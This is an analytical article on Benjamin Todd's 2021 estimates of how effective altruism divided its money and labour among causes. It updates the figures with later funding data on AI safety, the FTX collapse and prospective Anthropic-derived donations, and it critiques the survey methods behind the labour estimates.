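# Benjamin Todd's 2021 estimate of how effective altruism allocates money and labor

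## What Todd set out to measure, and why

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Its members group the world's problems into broad categories called cause areas. Near-term causes aim mainly to help people or animals alive now or soon, and the best known are global health and farm animal welfare. Longtermist causes aim mainly to improve the long-run future. Most longtermist work tries to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs), the risks of worldwide disaster from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. A smaller part, called broad longtermism, deals with matters such as how institutions make decisions rather than with any single risk. Members also spend time and money on the movement itself, for instance on recruiting people or comparing causes, which they call meta work.

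Four organizations matter most for tracing where these resources go. 80,000 Hours, which Benjamin Todd cofounded and was leading in 2021, advises people on careers that do good. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the largest EA grantmaker. Its money comes mainly from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. GiveWell evaluates charities and directs donations to global health programs. The Centre for Effective Altruism organizes conferences, runs an online forum and supports local groups.

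In August 2021 Todd published *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* on the 80,000 Hours website. He wanted to see how the movement divided its money and labor among causes, so that people could spot the causes getting too little of either. It was the second of two posts, after one in July on the movement's total resources. The figures are for 2019. Todd worked them out in early 2020, adjusted a few when he wrote the article, and called them "extremely rough estimates" that he had not checked with the people involved. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so he was well placed to know about the donors he was counting and had some stake in how they looked.

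Todd estimated that global health received the largest share of effective altruism's money in 2019, about 44%, but only about 6% of the labor of the movement's most engaged members. AI received about a tenth of the money, and Todd concluded that it was unfair to call the movement dominated by AI. The largest proportional gap between actual and preferred shares was in broad longtermism, which he estimated received about 1% of money and labor combined, while a group of the movement's leaders wanted about 9%.

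### The July 2021 post

Todd wrote the first post, *Is effective altruism growing?*, in response to people who thought the movement had stalled. They could point to flat search traffic for its name. He thought the money and people already committed were a better measure, and he estimated both.

Todd estimated the money at about $46 billion. Nearly half, $22.5 billion, came from the fortune behind Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. He calculated this by taking Forbes's $25 billion estimate of Moskovitz's wealth and assuming that 90% would go to EA causes. Another $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The remaining $7 billion or so came from GiveWell's other donors, other cryptocurrency holders, and people who had pledged to give. He discounted the pledges heavily. For example, he assumed that 80% of the members of Giving What We Can, who promise a share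 of their income, would drop out.

Some of Todd's smaller estimates are imprecise. He valued GiveWell's other donors at $3.3 billion, using $100 million a year and a 4% discount rate. At that rate, a permanent income of $100 million a year is worth $2.5 billion, and his figure fits a rate of 3%. The error hardly matters because he thought the total could easily be off by $10 billion. Ugarte, in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, found the total roughly plausible and updated some of the estimates.

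A more serious question is whose money the table should include. Todd left out donors such as Bill Gates, whose giving effective altruists would often endorse. *Questioning the new “EA is funding constrained” narrative* objects that this makes EA causes, especially global health, look shorter of money than they are. The Gates Foundation's endowment was $67.3 billion in 2022, more than everything in Todd's table combined. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how much money a cause can draw on, but Todd was asking a narrower question about the resources that people in the movement could hope to steer.

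Todd based his count of people on the EA Survey, a recurring open survey run by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which respondents rate their own involvement from 1 to 5. He explained the method in his October 2021 talk *The growth of effective altruism*. About 900 respondents to the 2019 survey described themselves as highly engaged (a rating of 4 or 5). The response rate can be estimated by checking how many people in a group of known size, such as the staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, filled in the survey. This gave a rate of about 40%, which implies about 2,300 highly engaged people in total. Including those who chose 3 brought the estimated number of active members to about 6,500.

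For 2020, Todd raised both numbers by about 14%, to 2,600 committed and 7,400 active members. The increase came from a lower estimate of the survey's response rate, since about as many people as before called themselves engaged in the 2020 survey. Todd thought there was a reasonable chance that the number of people had not grown that year.

### Stock and flow

The $46 billion is a stock, the amount donors had committed as of mid-2021 and might spend over decades. The July post also contains a flow, the amount donors spend in a year, which Todd put at about $420 million. Around 60% of this went through Open Philanthropy, 20% came from GiveWell's other donors and 20% from everyone else. Labor also has a stock, the 7,400 active members, and a flow, the work they do in a year.

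Todd preferred to judge growth by the stock, since it determines how much the movement can do in the long run. A donor may have good reasons to hold money back while learning how to spend it or hiring people to assess grants. But the August article covers flows, which was more practical because a grant has a recipient and therefore a cause, while a fortune that someone plans to give away over a lifetime may not yet be divided among causes.

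The choice affects all the article's conclusions about gaps. Suppose a donor sets aside $100 million for each of two causes. The first gets $10 million a year for ten years. The second is a young field with few projects to fund, so it gets $2 million a year for five years and then $18 million a year for the next five. In year one, the first cause gets 83% of the money, and anyone looking only at that year would call the second badly neglected. Todd thought something similar was happening in 2019, with spending on global health already large while other causes were still building capacity.

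Todd also compared annual spending with committed capital, describing $420 million as "just over 1%" of the total. The ratio is actually 0.9%, and it compares spending from around 2019 with wealth from July 2021, after a boom in technology stocks and cryptocurrencies. At a 2020 gathering of EA leaders, the median answer was that donors should give 3% of their capital each year. Todd saw the difference as one argument for giving sooner, though a fairly weak one by itself.

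Estimates of yearly flows also go out of date quickly. In November 2022, Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* put the yearly giving of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy at around $700 million and called Todd's $420 million "slightly less generous". The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Todd's covered all EA donors and was based on Open Philanthropy's average grants from 2017 to 2019.

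### What the collapse of FTX changed

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the movement's most famous case of earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate the income. Todd and his colleagues had met him at a student event at MIT in 2012. In July 2021, Todd wrote that FTX's success was arguably a huge vindication of the idea. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and federal prosecutors indicted Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours (2023) said it was a mistake to feature him as a positive example.

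Removing FTX from Todd's table reduces committed funding from $46.1 billion to $29.6 billion, a loss of 36%. Counting only the two largest donors, the loss is 42%, which is closer to the common claim that funding fell by almost half. Todd had warned that FTX's value could easily fall 80% in a market crash, and that its founders would probably crash the price if they tried to sell much of their stake. He was thinking of risks from markets and competitors, not misconduct.

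The loss weakens the July post's main argument, that the movement had a "funding overhang", or more money than its people could readily use. Todd illustrated it with numbers he called semi-made-up. A fund of $50 billion can yield 2%, or $1 billion, a year indefinitely. If the movement has 7,500 people and donors employ 30% of them at $100,000 each, wages take $225 million, leaving $775 million a year. Without FTX's $16.5 billion, the same calculation leaves $445 million. On these assumptions, the overhang shrinks by more than two-fifths but remains. Todd had by then stopped using the term for other reasons. In *Let’s stop saying funding overhang*, from July 2022, he objected that the term implies a "correct" amount of funding, and he preferred to talk about how good a project must be before donors will pay for it.

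FTX's collapse barely changes the estimate of how the movement divided its money in 2019. As late as July 2021, Todd put the giving of FTX's founders at only "millions per year", and they had not yet created a foundation. Even $10 million a year would have been about 2% of the $420 million given in 2019. The large grants came later. According to *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a post from November 2022, the FTX Foundation had given out $160 million by that September. The collapse therefore does undermine the estimate of what the movement had to spend in the future, and any account of its spending in 2022.

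### The portfolio view

Todd's reason for caring how the whole movement divides its resources, and not just which charity is best, goes back to 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016). There he described a "single player approach" to doing good, in which people compare what happens if they act with what happens if they don't, assuming everyone else's behavior stays the same. Todd thought this approach had worked well enough when the movement was small, but that it starts to fail in a community of thousands whose members respond to one another.

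A later 80,000 Hours article, *Doing good together*, illustrates the failure with a research institute that is $100,000 short. Other donors would probably have filled the gap in time, so a single player who credits a donation with everything the institute does with it overstates its effect. The donation still has some effect, because it frees those donors to give elsewhere. The size of that effect depends on where their money goes next, and so on the state of the whole portfolio.

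The alternative is to treat the community more like one agent. A person lists the opportunities good enough for the community to take, works out the ideal allocation of people across them, and then asks which move they could make to bring the actual allocation closer to the ideal. The August article applies this method to whole causes. It takes the actual allocation from grant records and surveys, and uses the leaders' answers as a stand-in for the ideal one.

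Using a gap to recommend where money should go relies on diminishing returns. If each further dollar in a cause does a little less good than the one before, a fixed budget does the most good when the last dollar in every cause does equal good. A cause below its ideal share has not reached that point, so the next dollar does more good there than in a cause above its share. If two causes are both underfunded, this reasoning alone doesn't show which should come first.

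Todd ranked the gaps in proportional terms. The common assumption that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources in a cause produces the same additional good, would justify this. Under that assumption, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the ideal share divided by the actual share. A cause that has 1% and ought to have 9% would offer nine times as much good per dollar as one already at its ideal share. Todd did not state this assumption, and it could easily fail in a new field with few good projects. He presented new grants and careers in broad longtermism mainly as a way to find out whether the area deserved much more.

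The argument also depends on the ideal split being roughly right and on resources being able to move. Many of GiveWell's donors will fund only global health, so coordination would not shift their money to AI. Money and people also need not be split the same way. In his October talk, Todd pointed out that a global health charity can hire capable staff from outside the movement, whereas organizations that promote effective altruism can hardly employ people who don't believe in it. He therefore thought it sensible for committed members to concentrate in areas where outsiders are hard to hire, while much of the money goes elsewhere. A cause that appears short of labor in the estimate may be fully staffed by people the EA Survey doesn't count.

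Todd did not want readers to rely heavily on the portfolio. He thought it was probably more important to compare specific opportunities with the standard that donors already apply. For someone choosing a career, he thought the portfolio should play "a minor role" compared with personal fit, the skills and connections a job would build, and other evidence about which problems are most pressing. For example, a doctor who believes that AI is a greater danger than pandemics may still do more good working on pandemics. Todd gave the gaps the most weight as a tiebreaker. He thought a person who could work on either global health or one of the neglected causes, and who was unsure which suited them better, should by default choose the neglected one.

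## Grant records: where the money went in 2019 and where it goes now

The gaps Todd wanted people to fill depend on how he counted the money. The table 80,000 Hours published in August 2021 divides about $416 million of yearly giving among ten areas.

| Cause area | $ million in 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 185 | 44% |
| Farm animal welfare | 55 | 13% |
| Biosecurity (preventing pandemics) | 41 | 10% |
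| Risks from AI | 40 | 10% |
| Near-term US policy | 32 | 8% |
| Meta work | 26 | 6% |
| Scientific research | 22 | 5% |
| Other GCRs | 11 | 3% |
| Other near-term work | 2 | under 1% |
| Other long-term work | 1.8 | under 1% |
| Total | 416 | 100% |

### How Todd built the table

Todd got most of the total from Open Philanthropy's public grants database. He averaged the grants for 2017 to 2019, adjusted them slightly, and arrived at about $260 million a year. Averaging matters because Open Philanthropy often makes grants that last three years or more. A $30 million grant made in 2017 to cover three years would appear in the database as $30 million that year and nothing in 2018 or 2019, although the charity would have $10 million a year to spend. But an average lags behind when funding for a cause is rising fast.

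Todd next added about $80 million that GiveWell had recorded from donors other than Open Philanthropy. He also added $20 million, GiveWell's best guess at how much more it had influenced but failed to track.

Todd guessed how much the remaining donors gave. He tallied the medium-sized donors he knew of who supported longtermist or meta work, rounded up to $30 million, and split the money among causes based on his impressions. He estimated animal welfare donations using EA Funds, a set of small grantmaking funds that had received about $9 million for animals and $11.6 million for longtermist and meta work. Applying that ratio to the $30 million gives $23 million for animals. He checked this against an estimate from Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, that it had influenced about $11 million. Todd found it plausible that this was half of the total. He added $5 million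 for global health donations that GiveWell had missed, and $1 million for climate change and mental health.

These parts add up to $419 million, which matches the table apart from rounding. About $340 million, or four-fifths, comes from records, and the rest is guesswork. Guesses make up about 14% of the money for global health but 42% of the money for farm animals. The farm animal guess is also based on the $30 million guess for other longtermist and meta donors, so an error in one affects the other. If those donors gave $20 million instead, the same ratio would put animal donors at about $16 million.

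### AI, meta work and the boundary of EA money

AI received 10% of the money, and Todd concluded from this that it didn't dominate the movement. Meta work received 6%, or 8% if the running costs of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell count as meta. He concluded that the movement was a long way from a "meta trap", in which people spend so much on promoting and studying the movement that too little reaches the causes. Both conclusions are only about money, and Todd had an interest in the second because his organization, 80,000 Hours, does meta work.

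Errors in the guesses are unlikely to overturn either conclusion. If Todd had overlooked another $30 million a year, adding it all to AI would raise the AI share to 16%, and adding it all to meta work instead would raise the meta share to 13%.

The choice of whose money to count matters much more. As in the July post, Todd left out the Gates Foundation and all other donors who don't give explicitly under the banner of effective altruism. Otherwise, he wrote, he might have had to include billions of dollars for global health, pandemic prevention and climate change. He called the boundary "very vague". Adding $1 billion of global health money would raise that cause's share of the total from 44% to 84% and cut AI's to 3%.

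Todd also counted everything Open Philanthropy gave, including its grants for US policy and scientific research. *Historical EA funding data* (Maule 2022) leaves out areas such as criminal justice reform and does not add estimates for unrecorded donors. By Maule's count, 63% of the $2.6 billion in recorded grants since 2012 went to global health. Todd had said that global health was the largest area but not a majority. Excluding US policy and scientific research from his table would raise global health's share to 51%.

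Even when grants are recorded, totals by cause can mislead. One reader of Maule's spreadsheet calculated that Open Philanthropy had given only $1.8 million to AI so far in 2022. Maule replied that the downloadable database kept only one label for each grant, so a single AI grant of more than $13 million had appeared under "longtermism".

### Counting the money since 2019

Rubens (2025) extended the series in *Historical EA funding data: 2025 update*. He combined the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, added totals from Animal Charity Evaluators, removed duplicates and adjusted for inflation. For 2025, he extrapolated from the months that looked complete. For example, GiveWell's records seemed complete to the end of June, so he doubled their total. He initially concluded that grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022.

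Readers then pointed out that much of the money was missing. Open Philanthropy's database might have lacked up to half of the organization's 2025 spending on GCRs, because Open Philanthropy publishes some grants late and others never. GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, about $155 million more than Rubens had estimated. He had also left out Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Rubens added this money and withdrew his finding of a decline. His new totals for 2024 and 2025 are more complete than those for earlier years, so comparing them doesn't show how fast funding grew.

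Counts based on published grants tend to understate the latest year. Todd's may too, because he calculated his figures in early 2020, when the database probably lacked some 2019 grants. Newer databases make counting easier but still involve guesswork. Manifund's *Trace*, for instance, gathers donations from more than twenty sources, but AI assigns most of its cause labels, and *Trace* uses estimates for funders that don't report.

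Giving What We Can avoids some of these problems by asking organizations how much they moved. Moore (2026) used their answers in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* to estimate that about $2 billion went to effective charities in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, moved about half of it. GiveWell's other donors gave about $490 million, and all remaining organizations together moved about the same amount. The table below compares his estimates with Todd's, combining AI, biosecurity, other GCRs and other long-term work into one category.

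| Cause area | 2019, $ million | 2019 share | 2025, $ million | 2025 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 185 | 44% | about 1,000 | about 50% |
| GCRs and other long-term work | 94 | 23% | about 600 | about 30% |
| Animal welfare | 55 | 13% | about 200 | about 10% |
| Climate change | no separate figure | – | about 100 | about 5% |
| Everything else | 82 | 20% | about 100 | about 5% |
| Total | 416 | 100% | about 2,000 | 100% |

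The figures for the two years are only roughly comparable. Todd counted money from donors who identified with effective altruism, while Moore counted money going to recipients that an impact-focused evaluator had recommended or funded. Moore would count a gift to a recommended climate charity from a donor who had never heard of effective altruism, but he counted only $180 million of the $300 million that Founders Pledge moved. He also left out several organizations that didn't share their figures, including some that fund AI safety. Todd's column is mostly a three-year average, whereas Moore's covers one year. Neither adjusts for inflation, and US prices rose by roughly a quarter between the two years. Moore used an AI model to help sort the money by cause, and he rounded heavily.

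Moore's categories also differ from Todd's. He has no line for meta work, or for US policy and scientific research, which made up 13% of Todd's total. This probably explains why global health's share seems to have grown. Among the three causes both list, global health had 55% of the money in 2019 and about 56% in 2025, while GCRs rose from 28% to 33% and animals fell from 16% to 11%. The fall for animals may be larger, because Moore's separate estimates for Coefficient Giving, GiveWell and everyone else add up to about $150 million for animals, not $200 million.

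Global health still receives the most money, mainly because of GiveWell's donors. In 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about 35% of its money to global health, 50% to global catastrophic risks and 10% to animals. Its 2019 giving was more even, with about 31% going to global health and 35% to longtermist and meta work combined. The 2019 figures come from subtracting the other donors from Todd's table.

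### How much goes to AI

Only part of the 30% for GCRs goes to AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) has the best figures for AI alone. The organization committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It granted $65 million for biosecurity in 2025. Todd estimated that AI received $40 million and biosecurity $41 million in 2019, so most of the growth in GCR funding has been in AI. Rubens's quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants similarly showed more money for AI and about the same as before for other catastrophic risks.

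Other donors add perhaps $150 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists $60 million from Longview Philanthropy in 2025, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $30 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures, and smaller sums from others. Some of these funders give to one another, so the sums overlap a little. Longtermist giving now focuses largely on AI. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about 86% of its roughly $34 million to AI in 2025 and most of the rest to biosecurity. Many of its grantees work on several problems, so the AI share could be from 82% to 89%.

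AI therefore received at least $351 million in 2025 and perhaps $500 million. That is 18% to 25% of Moore's $2 billion, compared with 10% in 2019. Part of the increase may come from differences in categorization, since Coefficient Giving's figure includes money for recruiting and training people, some of which Todd might have called meta work. Even so, Todd's 10% is far out of date. AI still received much less than global health in 2025.

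In a December 2024 post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Todd argued that AI safety needed more money. He wrote that the field had grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT, but funding had lagged behind. More than half of the philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and groups in the rationality community, which tries to improve how people reason. He guessed that organizations in these areas had access to only about a quarter of the available money. He had just helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he estimated that such applicants had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to win funding in that round. The fund had planned to give out $5 million to $15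 million and gave out over $19 million, but gaps remained.

Todd gave no yearly totals for funding or for the size of the field, so his claim about the lag rests largely on what he saw as a grant recommender. His more specific argument about access doesn't depend on total funding, because a field can have plenty of money while a think tank that its main donor won't fund has very little. Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which made giving in 2024 especially attractive.

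Funding for AI safety has since grown quickly, but most of it still comes from the same funder, Coefficient Giving, which supplied around 70% in 2025. In 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone. If all other giving stayed at its 2025 level, this would raise AI to at least 38% of the total, but the true share is probably lower because Coefficient Giving is also expanding its grants for global health and farm animals. Some of the $1 billion will also take years to spend. The $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, covers three years, and the $70 million or more for the research group Redwood Research covers two. Averaging 2024 to 2026, as Todd averaged the earlier grants, gives about $500 million a year. Coefficient Giving now says its main constraint is staff time.

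### Donors made rich by AI companies

Moore thinks a "third wave" of donors could bring the largest expansion in funding yet. Many people who are becoming wealthy from AI companies were part of the movement before they had much money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pledged 10% of his income through Giving What We Can when he was a student. Other new donors have given through GiveWell for years. Moore is unsure how much of this money will arrive, when it will arrive, and whether the donors will spend it according to EA principles.

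Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of giving. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund, but it hasn't announced when the fund will pay anything out. The news site TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock. The company would match this with about $53 billion. The seven cofounders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Their pledges aren't legally binding, and they haven't decided who will receive the money.

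Little of this wealth has reached charities so far. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and that the cofounders may have to wait until November. Anthropic did let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. Canelakes lists several commitments by the company itself: $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, $150 million for a fellowship that places workers at nonprofits, and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money went to a food bank and other local groups. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Not much of this would fit in Todd's table.

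The new money also makes Todd's boundary harder to apply. The foundation that controls OpenAI holds a 26% stake in the company, which *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values at about $130 billion. The *ai safety funder bulletin* estimates that the foundation will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would make it the third-largest funder in the field. Todd's rule would probably exclude it, because it doesn't give in the name of effective altruism.

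Even a small part of the Anthropic money could change the movement's priorities. If employees gave away 5% of their pledged $23 billion each year, that would be $1.15 billion, more than half of all the giving that Moore counted for 2025. Giving it all to AI safety would raise AI's share of the total from about 25% to 52%, while giving it all to global health would raise that cause's share from 50% to 68%. Some AI safety groups would have to refuse the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, 2026).

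Coefficient Giving is already spending more in anticipation. In its announcement, it cites the expected wave of donors as one reason for its larger AI grants, because organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use much more money well. Pollard reports that it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026 for a similar reason.

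## Surveys of what people work on, and the attempt to price their labor

Open Philanthropy's database records its grants, but no similar database records where effective altruists work. Todd's article, which 80,000 Hours published in August 2021, therefore used the 2019 EA Survey, in which respondents reported which causes they were currently working on. He took the answers of people who rated their involvement 5 out of 5. They could choose several causes, so he scaled the answers to add up to 100%.

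| Cause | Share of answers at level 5 |
|---|---|
| AI | 18% |
| Movement building | 15% |
| Rationality | 12% |
| Other near-term work (climate change, mental health) | 12% |
| Cause prioritization | 10% |
| Other GCRs | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 10% |
| Global health (called "global poverty" in the survey) | 6% |
| Biosecurity | 4% |
| Other | 4% |

Labor and money were distributed very differently, and not only in global health, which received 44% of the money. Movement building, rationality and cause prioritization, which Todd grouped as meta work, had 37% of the labor and 6% of the money. AI's share of labor was nearly twice its share of money, while biosecurity's was less than half. Todd thought people should consider this contrast when deciding what content would represent the movement fairly. Content that matched the movement's spending would be mostly about global health, while content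 that matched the work of its most committed members would be mostly about meta work and AI.

The percentages are shares of answers, not of hours. Suppose one person works only on AI, and another divides the week equally among AI, biosecurity and a local group. Together they give four answers, two of them for AI. Todd probably divided each cause's answers by the total, which would give AI 50%, although the two people spend two-thirds of their combined time on it.

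The rationality category is also broader than its name suggests. Rethink Charity, which ran the survey project with researchers from Rethink Priorities, calls it "Improving Rationality/Decision Making/Science" in its report on careers. A laboratory scientist could therefore have chosen it and been counted in Todd's total for meta work. The category was the most common answer among all respondents, whereas people with experience at EA organizations most often worked on meta, AI and animal welfare. The report's summary describes these as causes people were "researching/studying/working on", so some of the labor was probably studying.

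### How many people

To turn the shares into numbers of people, Todd needed to know how many were at level 5. He originally wrote that there were about 2,300. In October 2021 he added a note saying that this was the number at level 4 or 5, but he left the rest of the article unchanged. The text still describes 2,300 people as similar to those who answered 5 and 6,500 as similar to those who answered 4 or 5, and the table still lists 2,357 "5-engaged" people. His July post had defined both groups correctly, with 6,500 people at levels 3 to 5.

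Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* gives the correct number for level 5 alone. Of the 926 respondents at level 4 or 5, 456 chose 5. At the 40% response rate, that implies about 1,140 people at level 5. Todd had estimated about 1,000 in 2020.

That rate was similar in several groups: 39% in a poll of staff at three EA organizations, 40% among active users of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and 43% among regular attendees of local groups. This similarity lends some support to the estimated total, but it doesn't show that people in every cause were equally likely to respond.

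The effect of Todd's error depends on which group he wanted to count. If he wanted both levels, the total is right and only the label is wrong. He had checked the causes of level-4 respondents and found them so similar to those of level-5 respondents that he didn't redo the tables, although including level 4 would have moved the split slightly away from longtermism. If he wanted only level 5, every headcount in the table is about twice what it should be, and the count would fall from 430 to about 210 for AI and from 133 to about 65 for global health. Counting both levels is probably closer to his purpose, because he wrote that he would look at level 4 as well if he repeated the analysis.

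### Adding labor to money

Todd then guessed that a year of work was worth $100,000 on average over a career. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 10. At that price, 2,357 people provide $236 million of labor a year. Adding the $416 million in donations gives $652 million, of which 64% is money and 36% is labor.

A cause's share of the combined total is therefore a weighted average of its shares of money and labor, with money weighted at 64% and labor at 36%. Global health has 44% of the money and 6% of the labor, so its combined share is about 30%. Pricing labor higher or counting more people would move every cause's combined share closer to its share of labor.

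A commenter on 80,000 Hours' EA Forum copy of the post thought the price should be closer to $400,000. The commenter guessed that more than 20 people doing direct work could each make over $10 million a year by earning to give. Twenty such people would account for $200 million, almost as much as Todd's value for everyone's labor. They had also presumably chosen work that did more good than donating the money would.

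The table below shows Todd's result, the result with only the 1,140 people at level 5, and the result at $400,000. Because of rounding, some columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause | People in Todd's table | 2,357 people at $100,000 | 1,140 people at $100,000 | 2,357 people at $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 133 | 30% | 36% | 18% |
| Meta work | 885 | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| AI | 430 | 13% | 11% | 16% |
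| Animal welfare | 221 | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Biosecurity | 96 | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Other GCRs | 239 | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| Everything else | 353 | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| Total value | – | $652 million | $530 million | $1,359 million |

With Todd's headcount, meta work overtakes global health as the largest category once a year of labor is worth more than about $211,000. With the level-5 headcount and the price of $400,000, the two are nearly tied, at 23% and 24%. If Todd's price were wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, global health's share of the total could range from 11% to 42%, and meta work's from 8% to 33%. AI would stay between 10% and 17%, because its shares of money and labor are closer together.

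Todd agreed that the price was very uncertain. He thought the commenter's guess about high earners was plausible, but said the relevant group was the 7,000 most engaged members, who might donate several times less on average than people doing direct work. His own table priced only 2,357 people. He said the average was hard to estimate because it depends heavily on a few exceptionally valuable people, so he mostly preferred to look at money and people separately.

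Some of Todd's observations about the table depend on the price he put on labor. He called AI "balanced" because it had $40 million of funding and $43 million of labor. At $400,000 per person per year, its labor would be worth $172 million, and AI would look heavily staffed for its funding. Animal welfare, which he called "funding heavy", would also have more labor than money. The number of people for each $1 million of funding doesn't depend on the price. Meta work had about 34, AI 11, animal welfare 4, biosecurity 2 and global health fewer than 1. Halving the headcount would halve these numbers without changing their order.

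Todd's method may also double count. If a donor pays a researcher $100,000 and the researcher's work is worth $100,000, the method counts $200,000 of resources. That makes sense only if the price assigned to the work represents its value beyond the salary. Todd didn't say whether it did, and in his July post he had also used $100,000 as the cost of employing someone.

### What a hire is worth

In the July post on the 80,000 Hours website, Todd estimated that a year of work was worth $50,000 to $500,000, or $1 million to $10 million for a person with 20 years left in their career. For 7,400 active members, that comes to between $7.4 billion and $74 billion, and he chose about $20 billion as the central estimate. That is roughly $135,000 a year for each person, not far from the $100,000 in the August article, but both numbers are Todd's guesses, so their agreement is weak evidence that either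 is right.

In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees of the Meta Coordination Forum, a small gathering focused on organizations that build the EA community. Rethink Priorities asked them to imagine someone with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire at their organization, and to estimate how much money would be as valuable to the community as that person joining. The mean answer was about $2.0 million for a junior hire and $7.3 million for a senior one. Spread evenly over 20 years, these come to about $102,000 and $365,000 a year, close to the prices Todd and the commenter had proposed.

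But most of the people in Todd's table were not hires at core organizations. Only 207 respondents to the entire 2019 survey worked at an EA organization, so at least three-quarters of the 926 at level 4 or 5 did not. The 2024 answers aren't about these others, many of whom may do equally valuable work elsewhere.

The answers also varied, typically by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some found the questions hard to understand. A few large answers pull the means well above the value of a typical hire. That is less of a problem for Todd's purpose, since multiplying by a headcount requires a mean. Some attendees also had a stake in high values. Rethink Priorities calculated that a project that brought in one such junior person a year would seem to justify a budget of $2 million.

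The same leaders gave much lower values when they considered who else might do the job. On average, they valued having their preferred candidate rather than their second choice at about $89,000 for a junior position and $455,000 for a senior one. They estimated that an empty junior position would cost the organization about $272,000, and an empty senior one about $1.45 million. The value of a person's labor therefore depends partly on whether someone nearly as good is available, and no single price can account for that in every cause.

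### Whom the survey counts and whom it misses

The method probably overstates labor on meta work. The survey's description of level 5 includes leading an EA group and working at an EA-aligned organization, so selecting people at that level favors movement builders, many of whom are volunteers. One commenter estimated that the 885 people in Todd's meta category did the work of about 450 full-time staff. Using that figure would reduce the value of their labor from $88 million to $45 million and meta's share of the combined total from 18% to 12%. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 730 people had organized local groups, so a large part-time contribution is plausible.

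People outside meta also work part time. Todd counts a full year of labor for every highly engaged person, but he noted in July that about twice as many members were building skills and credentials for later as were prioritizing immediate impact. In the 2024 EA Survey, 42% of highly engaged respondents said their main approach to doing good was working full time on an impactful cause, and another 17% said it was donating. If the shares were the same in 2019, only about 1,000 of Todd's 2,357 people were working full time on such a cause. Some of the others were donors whose gifts he had already counted as money.

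The survey misses many animal welfare workers. A commenter with experience in the field guessed that fewer than 10% of employees at some large groups funded by Open Philanthropy, such as The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, engaged with EA material on other subjects, and that even fewer would fill in the EA Survey. If so, the 221 people in Todd's table are only a small part of the workforce that the $55 million supported, and the label "funding heavy" is weak evidence about whether the cause had enough staff.

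The same is true of global health on a much larger scale. Another commenter said that a huge workforce outside the movement already does the global health work that effective altruists want done, whereas in AI and biosecurity, effective altruists often disagree with others in the field about what to work on. Todd agreed that this was a factor, and it fits the argument in his October talk for concentrating committed members where outsiders are hard to hire. By that reasoning, 6% of the labor and 44% of the money could be a sensible combination for global health. But Todd considered the outside workforce only a moderate reason to donate to global health over a cause such as biosecurity, since a donor could also pay to build up the biosecurity workforce or invest the money until that workforce had grown.

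Other near-term work, mainly mental health and climate change, had 12% of the labor but less than 1% of the money. Its share of labor was high partly because a psychologist with ordinary patients could truthfully report working on mental health. Among respondents employed by EA organizations, only about 5% of answers were mental health and about 2% were climate change.

### Where people work now

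There appears to be no direct repeat of the 2019 question. The 2020 survey left it out, and Rethink Priorities (2022) made the next survey substantially shorter so that testers could finish it in 10 minutes or less. Research was the most common career strategy in *EA Survey 2022* and also among highly engaged respondents in 2024, at 22%, followed by government and policy at 13%. These answers can't be used to update Todd's table because they don't show which cause someone works on. A researcher might be studying malaria or AI.

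The 2024 answers bear on the problem of part-time organizers. Only 7% of highly engaged respondents chose community building as their main career strategy, compared with 15% for movement building in 2019. The movement may have changed, but one would also expect a lower number when people can choose only one answer.

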